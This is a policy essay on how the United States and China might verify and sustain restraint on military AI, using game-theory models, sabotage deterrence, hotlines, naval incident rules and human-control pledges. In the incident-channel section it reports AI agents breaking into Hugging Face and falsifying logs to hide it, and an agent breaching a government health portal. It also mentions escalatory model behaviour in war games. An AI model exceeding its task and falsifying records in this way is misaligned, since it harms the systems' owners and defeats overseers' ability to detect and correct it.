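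A related technique, confidential computing, uses protected areas inside a chip to keep code and data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. Both navies could approve a test program and run it on a secret model, and the inspector would see only the result. Companies already sell AI services that work this way. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) argues that users of these services should be able to examine everything that leaves the protected area. An inspected navy would want the same right, so it could check that the inspector had learned only what the two sides agreed to share.

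The technique is used commercially, but it may not be secure enough for rival militaries. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and a warship's owner would have physical access to the chip. The proofs are also still at the research stage.

### Shared tests

Two navies could agree on a set of tests and each run them on its own systems. The tests might include an airliner off its route, a jammed radar and a drone that turns suddenly towards the ship. Perry World House notes that many standards and testing practices are already partly public because AI began as a commercial technology. States can therefore refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

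Of these proposals, shared tests could probably start soonest, because they need no new hardware and no foreign inspectors. They would also help each navy find faults in its own systems, even if it never told its rival the results. The rival would be less sure what to conclude from a reported pass, because the reporting navy might have trained the system on the test scenarios or be using a different version at sea.

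Test results also depend on the scenarios chosen. GPT-5.2 looked restrained about nuclear weapons in one test and reckless in another, so a navy could report an excellent score by picking the kind of test in which its AI looks restrained. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI is still at an early stage, so even honest navies may not know which tests best predict behaviour in a crisis.

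Working on the tests together could settle some of this before treaty negotiations begin. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. The treaty banning all nuclear tests later adopted many of the group's ideas. Daley thinks AI researchers would have to work much faster, in short cycles they could revise.

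### How much checking is enough?

Better technology can worsen the trade-off as well as ease it. Daley observes that the AI tools that help inspectors spot violations also help them work out other secrets from the same data. The inspected state then shares less, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and critics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access. He proposes designing inspections so that the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He doubts this would break the cycle but thinks it could slow it.

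No instrument can measure how much doubt a government should accept about a rival's compliance. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verifying a ban would have required inspectors. A similar bargain on military AI would cover behaviour a rival can see for itself, such as how close an autonomous boat comes to a foreign ship, but not the software.

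## Keeping restraint going without an enforcer

A Chinese frigate's crew can see an American autonomous boat come closer than an agreed 500 metres, but no court can punish the US Navy for it. China's main remedy is to stop keeping the agreement too. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, that threat can be enough to sustain restraint if both states expect to keep dealing with each other and care about those future dealings.

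### Why cheating may not pay

When a Prisoner's Dilemma repeats, each state can use a grim trigger, which means it cooperates until it catches the other cheating and then never cooperates again. A state that cheats earns T until its rival notices and P in every period after that. If both keep the agreement, each earns R in every period.

Let δ (delta) be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period counts as 9 now. When a state needs *k* periods to detect cheating, restraint is at least as good as cheating if

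δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

Suppose *T* is 5, *R* is 3, *P* is 1 and δ is 0.9. The right side is then 0.5. The left side is 0.53 when detection takes six periods and 0.48 when it takes seven, so restraint holds only if detection takes no more than six periods. Each state's total payoff from restraint is 30, compared with 28.7 from cheating if detection takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven.

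| Change to the example | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| The future matters more (δ rises to 0.95) | 13 periods |
| The future matters less (δ falls to 0.8) | 3 periods |
| Racing together is less harmful (*P* rises to 2) | 3 periods |
| Cheating pays more (*T* rises to 9) | 2 periods |

Verification therefore doesn't have to be immediate. If a period is a month, each navy can take up to half a year to discover that the other has broken the rules. That is plenty of time to notice boats that keep coming too close, but may not be enough to discover a secret change to their software.

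The punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. Once both states are racing and earning 1 instead of 3, both would gain by returning to restraint. A state that expects its rival to return to restraint quickly has less reason to fear being caught.

### When an accident looks like cheating

A grim trigger does badly if states make mistakes. Suppose that in each period there is a 5% chance that an accident on one side looks like a violation to the other. More than half of all agreements would then collapse within 14 periods, even if nobody cheated.

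A milder rule is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. It won both of the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. But those programs saw each other's moves without error. Suppose navies A and B both follow tit for tat, and one of A's boats accidentally rams one of B's. B retaliates in the next period, A retaliates in the one after, and they keep alternating until another accident breaks the pattern. If *S* is 0, they earn an average of 2.25 per period in the long run instead of 3. The average is the same however rare accidents are, because feuds last longer when accidents are rarer.

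A generous version of tit for tat lets some violations pass. If each navy ignores a quarter of them at random, an accident leads to three retaliations on average. A quarter is also about the most a navy can safely ignore with these payoffs. A rival that cheats once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next period if the navy punishes it. With a 75% chance of punishment and δ at 0.9, the expected loss is 2.03, just above the gain. If the navy ignored a third of violations, the expected loss would be only 1.8, and the rival would gain from occasional cheating.

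Forgiveness is easier to exploit when a rival can predict it. A navy that retaliates only after two violations in a row will never punish a rival that cheats every other period, and that rival earns an average of 4 per period. Axelrod found that this rule would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second.

Another remedy is contrition, in which a state that caused an accident accepts one retaliation without hitting back. The feud then ends immediately, and a state that cheats deliberately still faces retaliation. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found that generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, and that contrition worked even better against players that had.

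But contrition works only if the state at fault knows that it is at fault, so it helps when a machine takes a wrong action but not when it misclassifies a rival's action. A navy usually knows whether it ordered its boat to ram another. If the boat made a normal turn and the rival's software classified it as an attack, neither side thinks it has done anything wrong.

A state can also disguise a violation as an accident. One defence is to count incidents instead of judging each one. Suppose 5% of a rival's patrols normally end in an accident. A navy that tolerates up to ten incidents in 100 patrols will wrongly punish an honest rival about 1% of the time. If disguised violations raise the rate to 15%, the navy will catch the rival about 90% of the time. But the navy has to wait for 100 patrols, and a careful rival can cheat a little and stay under the limit.

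Agreements about military AI are easier to keep when the AI is predictable to its operators, because fewer accidents leave less room to hide cheating. If only 1% of patrols normally end in an accident, the navy can lower the limit to three and still wrongly punish an honest rival only about 2% of the time.

People seem to do best when they are slow to retaliate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the computer sometimes changed their moves. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, successful players tended not to retaliate for the first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing. The players risked only small sums of money, though, and a navy that does not retaliate for a first attack could lose a ship.

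### Pacing a race

The payoffs in these games stay the same from one period to the next, but in a technology race the danger can grow as the technology advances. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

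Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than a firm's full speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology stays at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β (beta). The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together at speed *g*.

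Which of these can last depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous racing is. The example column below uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

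If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is below this limit, both prefer to race, as in Deadlock. A leader that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above this higher limit. Between the two limits, the firms are in something like an assurance game. With a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races earns 0.3448 per unit of current profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again. It would earn more if both paced.

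Military rivals may care mostly about being ahead of each other, which in the model means β is close to α. If β rises from 1 to 1.9 in the example, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper limit stays at 1. Such rivals gain almost nothing by racing together, so they share an interest in pacing even when the danger is small. But over nearly the whole range, they can also get stuck in a race.

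Pacing may also come too late. A leader that is already far beyond the safety level keeps racing, because safety would take a long time to catch up and the leader's existing technology would stay dangerous in the meantime.

When each firm can see the other's progress immediately, the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing whenever both prefer pacing to racing. Similarly, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, faster detection leaves less to gain from cheating. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm's technology becomes visible only when it is deployed, after a fixed delay. Pacing is harder to sustain in this version because a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot remove by racing later.

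Pacing can survive longer delays when the technology is more dangerous. Suppose every technology above the safety level is equally dangerous, the discount rate is 3, and the other numbers are as in the example. With a hazard of 0.6, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.09 units of time. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61. Above a hazard of 1, pacing survives any delay.

The model implies that firms could gain by revealing their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. Militaries would find this harder, since an inspector who can see a secret project may also learn how to defeat it. The model also excludes accidental violations and assumes that a disaster hurts the firms only by ending their profits.

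Faster detection can sometimes make restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival might be a type that never stops. Firms with little trust in each other race until disaster strikes, while firms with moderate trust may either stop early or race to disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make early stopping impossible, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped. If detection becomes fast enough, early stopping becomes possible again.

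### Threatening to sabotage a cheat

Under a grim trigger, a state that cheats can benefit until its rival catches it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a threat meant to stop the state before it benefits. The paper argues that a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. The sabotage could start with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The paper's main concern is superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

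If lasting restraint is worth 30 to a state, a successful bid for dominance 100 and a sabotaged bid 10, the state will hold back only when its rival has at least a 78% chance of stopping the bid. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the American AI research institute MIRI, doubts that sabotage is that effective. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, sabotage slowed AI development on both sides but never halted it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage is useful even if a rival keeps going, because the threat can steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on defences. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that sabotage would prevent the project.

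Detection is also difficult. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A rival may not even see those steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful because states could deliberately increase visibility and their ability to sabotage each other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

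Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that a threat can deter even if its red line is inexact. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly where that limit lies. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. The victim does lose work either way, but a government that mistakes the sabotage for an ordinary fault in its data centre does not learn that it has gone too far.

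The same example shows how sabotage could escalate. If Washington might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, Beijing may decide that sabotage is too dangerous to attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that if better security rules out cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left, and a state could fire them at a data centre that it wrongly believes is training a dangerous system. They add that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they do not know which risk is greater.

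Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then respond with effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays AI development by at least six months. The numbers are personal judgements, but they illustrate that a delay of this kind depends on all three steps happening.

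Sabotage is even less suited to enforcing rules about AI already in military service. Destroying a data centre would not remove software from a thousand boats. Tampering with the boats would make them less predictable to their operators. CSET warns that a government may escalate immediately if it discovers tampering in a crisis.

### When one side could win for good

Repetition restrains a state only if there will be another round. Suppose a secretly fielded AI system has some chance of permanently disabling the rival's forces, which would give the cheating state a payoff of 5 in every period from then on. If the system fails, the rival punishes the cheating state as before. With δ at 0.9 and detection after one period, cheating pays if the chance of success is above 44%. If detection takes six periods, the threshold falls to about 6%, because slow detection already makes cheating almost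 as profitable as restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even human-level AI would give a state such a victory, since rivals could steal the technology or attack the project. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If the value of racing alone drops to 3, a state gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back.

Leaders act on what they believe about a first strike, as they did in 1914. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. They want the United States to become more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience,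 together with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive attack. A country that can survive falling behind has less reason to strike first, and its rival gains less by cheating.

### Leaders with little time

The weight a state puts on the future depends partly on who governs it. Suppose a leader values next year at 0.9 times this year, but also has a 30% chance of losing office each year and does not care what happens afterwards. The leader's δ is then 0.63, and restraint can survive a detection delay of only one year instead of six. Cooperation can unravel completely if everyone knows when the dealings will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so there is no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. This may help explain why GPT-5.2 escalated further in Payne's games with a deadline.

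A crisis can shorten a long-serving leader's horizon too. If the leader thinks there is a 50% chance that war will end all cooperation before the next period, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.45. With the original payoffs, restraint then fails even if the rival detects cheating after a single period. An agreement that works for years may therefore break down in a crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous.

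Better monitoring doesn't solve the problem of having no enforcer. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises a proposed American–Chinese agreement on AI development for treating verification as if it could hold a deal together. Verification can show that a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule after its leaders or its relative power have changed.

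### A third power outside the deal

Countries besides the United States and China also have military AI. Suppose Russia keeps fielding poorly tested systems while the United States and China hold back, and this lowers their payoffs from mutual restraint from 3 to 2 but leaves their other payoffs unchanged. With δ at 0.9, their agreement can then survive a detection delay of only two periods instead of six, even if they trust each other as much as before.

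A third power can also cause incidents that the other two blame on each other. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. If the United States blamed China for a Russian attack, it might abandon an agreement that China had kept. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

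Smaller wars can also strain an agreement. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that India and Pakistan now have opposing great powers behind them for the first time, and that six outside states are involved in Sudan's war. No Cold War proxy conflict led to a great-power war, which they attribute partly to decisions taking hours and to the distance between great powers and the forces they backed. Autonomous weapons could reduce both the time and the distance. A great power that had promised not to use certain AI weapons could also let a partner test them. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars will probably make great-power war more likely as AI advances, but they do not estimate by how much.

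Adding the third power to the agreement would help only if the others could punish it without punishing each other. This is possible with rules about how close boats may come, because two navies can stop keeping their distance from a third while still keeping it from each other. It is much harder with limits on AI development, because a state that speeds up its programme to punish one cheat also threatens every state that kept its word.

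## Hotlines, incident rules and pledges of human control

Two navies can agree to set up a hotline, follow rules for encounters between their ships, or leave certain decisions to people, all without letting foreign inspectors on board. These measures can't show what software a warship is running. They mostly matter after a machine has made a mistake, when a rival has to work out whether the act was deliberate and how to respond.

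### Telephone lines

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. They chose a teletype line over a telephone because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give people time to think.

The hotline proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Moscow could have thought the United States was entering the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain what the aircraft were doing. A 1971 agreement committed each superpower to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

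A hotline lowers the chance that a rival mistakes an accident for a deliberate act, but it doesn't change what either side gains from cheating. In the earlier chain of errors, the chance of war was 0.5%. If an explanation gets through in time in 90% of cases, and the rival believes it and stands down in half of those, the chance falls to 0.275%. If the explanation gets through in time in only 20% of cases, the chance is still 0.45%.

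The record between the United States and China looks more like the second case. They have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008, but Beijing did not answer the American calls about its balloon in 2023. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. If she is right, an unanswered call is not evidence of hostile intent, but an American commander with minutes to decide has no way of knowing that.

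Better equipment would not solve this problem, but leaders could authorise duty officers in advance to send one short message, saying, for instance, that they know of no order for the act and are investigating. This would commit the government to very little, so a junior officer might be allowed to send it.

The two militaries are at least discussing crisis communications. In September 2026 their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A joint working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported. The talks should be judged by whether they produce a rule about who may answer a call and how soon.

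### A channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in September, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. A few days later, at a summit in Washington, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

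The United States and China do not seem to have settled on a name for the technology. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed on it, while the Chinese foreign ministry continued to use "AI".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian proposed that the two governments use their November talks to define what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report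 would take the channel beyond voluntary confidence-building, since somebody would have to establish that a report was missing.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

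It is unclear whether the November round happened. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave its date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the officials met or announced a result.

The channel is also oddly placed, because Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, both deal mainly with economic policy. That may suit an incident involving a runaway program from a private company, but if a patrol boat rams a frigate, the two navies need to talk. An AI-driven intrusion into a military network could fall to either group, and officials might spend the first hour deciding whom to call.

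Trump has limited what Americans may share. CBS News quotes him as saying he is "not looking to open it up" while the United States leads. A simple warning reveals no secrets about how a model works, but the evidence needed to make a rival believe it might reveal some.

### Accident, unauthorised act or attack

Such a channel might have to handle incidents like two in 2026 that involved AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

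Neither case involved two rival powers. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He doubts that either government knows how it would assure the other that no attack was under way.

Imagine that agents running in the United States turn up in the control systems of a Chinese port.

| What Washington tells Beijing | What Beijing would still need to know | What would support the claim |
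|---|---|---|
| It was an accident: the agents went beyond their task | Whether they have stopped | A shutdown that the port's engineers can observe |
| It was unauthorised: a company, an officer or a hacker sent them without government approval | Who controls them now | Action against whoever was responsible, and technical details for blocking the agents |
| The cause is unknown | What the agents might do next | The same technical details, and a time for the next report |

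An American government that had ordered the intrusion could send any of these messages too, so the most useful part of a notice is the information an attacker would not want to give away. If Beijing thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely, and Washington would say "accident" either way, the message should not change Beijing's mind. But if Washington also hands over the details needed to expel the agents, which it would do 90% of the time after an accident and 10% after an attack, Beijing should be 90% sure that it was an accident.

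The "unauthorised" category is hard to apply. In September Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face intrusion and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. That separates the company's responsibility from the government's, but a rival may not accept the distinction, either because it suspects that the company was working for the state or because it thinks a state should control its companies.

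Governments also need to find out about incidents before they can report them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. If AI agents falsify logs, even the company may need time to learn what happened.

Then the two sides have to choose a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce far more notices, which would give officials practice and build a record of cases, but officials would be more likely to treat each message as urgent under Chan's.

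Whatever the reporting threshold, a state has a reason to keep quiet about incidents its rival won't notice. If admitting an incident does a state 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and a rival that discovers a concealed incident responds with 10 units of harm, the state should report only when the chance of discovery is above 20%. The channel would then mostly carry news that the rival was likely to learn anyway. It would still be worth having, because the rival can't retaliate for unreported incidents it never discovers.

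### Rules for ships that meet

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 committed both navies to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. It did not limit the number of ships on either side or set a minimum distance between them. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

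Dangerous encounters became less common. The American and Soviet navies largely followed the rules in October 1973, when their large fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. But the rules did not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

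A captain can see for herself when another ship breaks naval incident rules, so the rules need no inspectors. They also change how she can interpret the other ship's actions. Once both navies have promised not to point their guns at each other, a captain who sees a gun turn towards her ship has more reason for alarm.

Clear incident rules make misreadings rarer, but each one that still happens damages trust more. In the earlier model of misreading, a state was 80% sure that its rival was peaceful, and a peaceful act looked hostile 5% of the time. A single misreading cut that trust to 17%. If clear rules reduce the misreading rate to 1%, a single misreading cuts trust to 4%, because an act that looks hostile is then less likely to be innocent. A way to explain accidents is therefore more valuable when incident rules are in place.

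The United States and China have their own version, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, and later added rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times reports that officers met under the agreement in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules over the past year and chose topics for 2027.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI that applies lessons from these maritime talks. They find that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in talking. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

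The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is poorly suited to uncrewed boats. It defined a warship partly by its having a crew under naval discipline, and an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to follow a signal or answer the radio. In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to set rules for how autonomous craft behave. They also suggested marking these craft and keeping them out of agreed areas.

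Each idea involves a trade-off. A frigate captain who saw a mark on an autonomous patrol boat would know that a sudden turn might be a software fault. She would also know that she could sink the boat without killing anyone. An off-limits area would prevent encounters, but the two governments would have to agree on where it lies, which is difficult in waters that both want to patrol.

A navy can program a distance rule into every uncrewed boat, and the software will apply it on every patrol, which a crew might not. But the rule would also have to bind crewed frigates, or they could use it to push the boats aside. In late 2026 the Autonomous Incidents Agreement was still a proposal, even though the two navies already had an annual meeting where they could have discussed it.

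### Promises about who decides

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Four months earlier, *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (The Diplomat, 2024) had called a formal pact on this "highly implausible". That forecast was right in a narrow sense, because the leaders issued a statement with no means of verification rather than a formal pact.

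The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was probably easy to make. Few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, so they give up little by keeping it. The main exception is a state that wants to threaten automatic retaliation.

The Lima statement also covers only a small part of the danger. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes the president's authority over nuclear weapons from the wider network of warning and communications systems that supports it. A president might have only minutes to question an AI system's false warning of an attack, and could personally order a launch because of it without violating the statement.

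Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found that no framework dealt specifically with AI in nuclear forces and that existing efforts focused on keeping humans in control. They want governments to consider how much control people need to keep, and to draw clear red lines on the extent and type of AI in nuclear and related systems.

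In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security that began in 2019. According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and add protections for energy, finance and health care. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

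An attack on a nuclear command system is especially dangerous because it may look like the first step of a nuclear strike, which gives the victim a reason to act before it loses contact with its forces. The victim may detect the intrusion but can't tell whether a person approved it.

Even so, a government that had made the pledge could not excuse an intrusion by saying "our AI did this by itself" without admitting that it had broken its promise. Each government would therefore have more reason to keep its agents under control, but also more reason to deny an intrusion by an agent that escaped. Such a pledge needs to treat a promptly admitted breach more leniently than a concealed one, or it will discourage the notices that a hotline depends on.

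Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when The Straits Times reported on them. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which sounded broader than the proposals. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving three versions of the agreement.

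| Bessent's version | Would it cover a boat that fires on a frigate without human approval? |
|---|---|
| Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes | Yes |
| AI should not be autonomous for major military actions | Only if one shot counts as major |
| No major operation should start without a human being involved | Probably not, if a person sent the boat on patrol |

The unapproved shot could start an accidental war, and two of the three versions may not cover it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", which is not specifically about armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed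 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because he worries that the two countries will use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. A useful definition would have to mention time and independent information as well as approval, since people approved the Patriot shot that hit a British aircraft in 2003.

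Experts have worked on the vocabulary for years. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that American and Chinese members of the unofficial dialogue wrote parallel lists of terms so that each side would know what the other meant. But Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that they had not finished a common glossary and that "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terms.

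Vague language may help make agreement possible. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. She calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity also makes it harder for an officer to judge whether the other side has just broken its word.

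### When a promise is more than cheap talk

A promise that nobody can check may still work as a focal point. Schelling used focal points to explain how people coordinate when several outcomes are possible. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. They had no reason to prefer the station except that the other person would probably think of it too.

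Suppose two militaries would each accept whatever limit on AI the other accepts. They might require human approval for every shot, for every attack on a crewed ship, or only for nuclear weapons. Any of these limits could last if both militaries expected it to, but they need to know which one to expect, and they can learn this from a public statement.

Simple limits work best. Schelling observed that "no gas" was an easier rule for enemies to keep in the Second World War than "some gas" would have been, because a partial limit raises questions about how much, where and against whom. "No machine may decide to use nuclear weapons" is similarly clear. "No major operation without a human being involved" has the same problem as a partial limit, because the two sides can disagree about what "major" and "involved" mean.

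In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that intends to cheat will promise restraint as readily as an honest one, so a rival learns nothing from the promise, however clear it is. Economists call such a message cheap talk.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that the same problem can arise in an assurance game. With the payoffs used earlier, a state that has decided to field its AI fast gets 3 if its rival makes its systems predictable and 2 if the rival doesn't. A state therefore wants its rival to hold back whether or not it plans to do so itself, and will promise restraint either way. Gary Charness later tested Aumann's example in the laboratory and found that people cooperated much more when they could send a message before choosing. The sums were small, but the result suggests that people often give promises more weight than the theory implies they should.

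A navy has no reason to lie about traffic rules. If it announces that its boats always pass on the right in narrow channels, a lie would cause a collision that damages its own boat. Promises without enforcement should therefore work better for passing rules, signals and the format of incident reports than for delaying a weapon.

A promise can also become more credible if breaking it would harm the state that made it. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, *T* was 4 and *R* was 3. If a state loses reputation worth 1.5 by breaking a public promise that its rival has kept, *T* falls to 2.5, below *R*, and the game becomes an assurance game. Breaking the unwritten agreement that Bessent described is unlikely to do such damage, because Beijing can say that it never agreed to his wording. Putting the promise into orders and training would make it more credible, because many officers would then know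 if their own government broke it.

### Summits, declarations and votes

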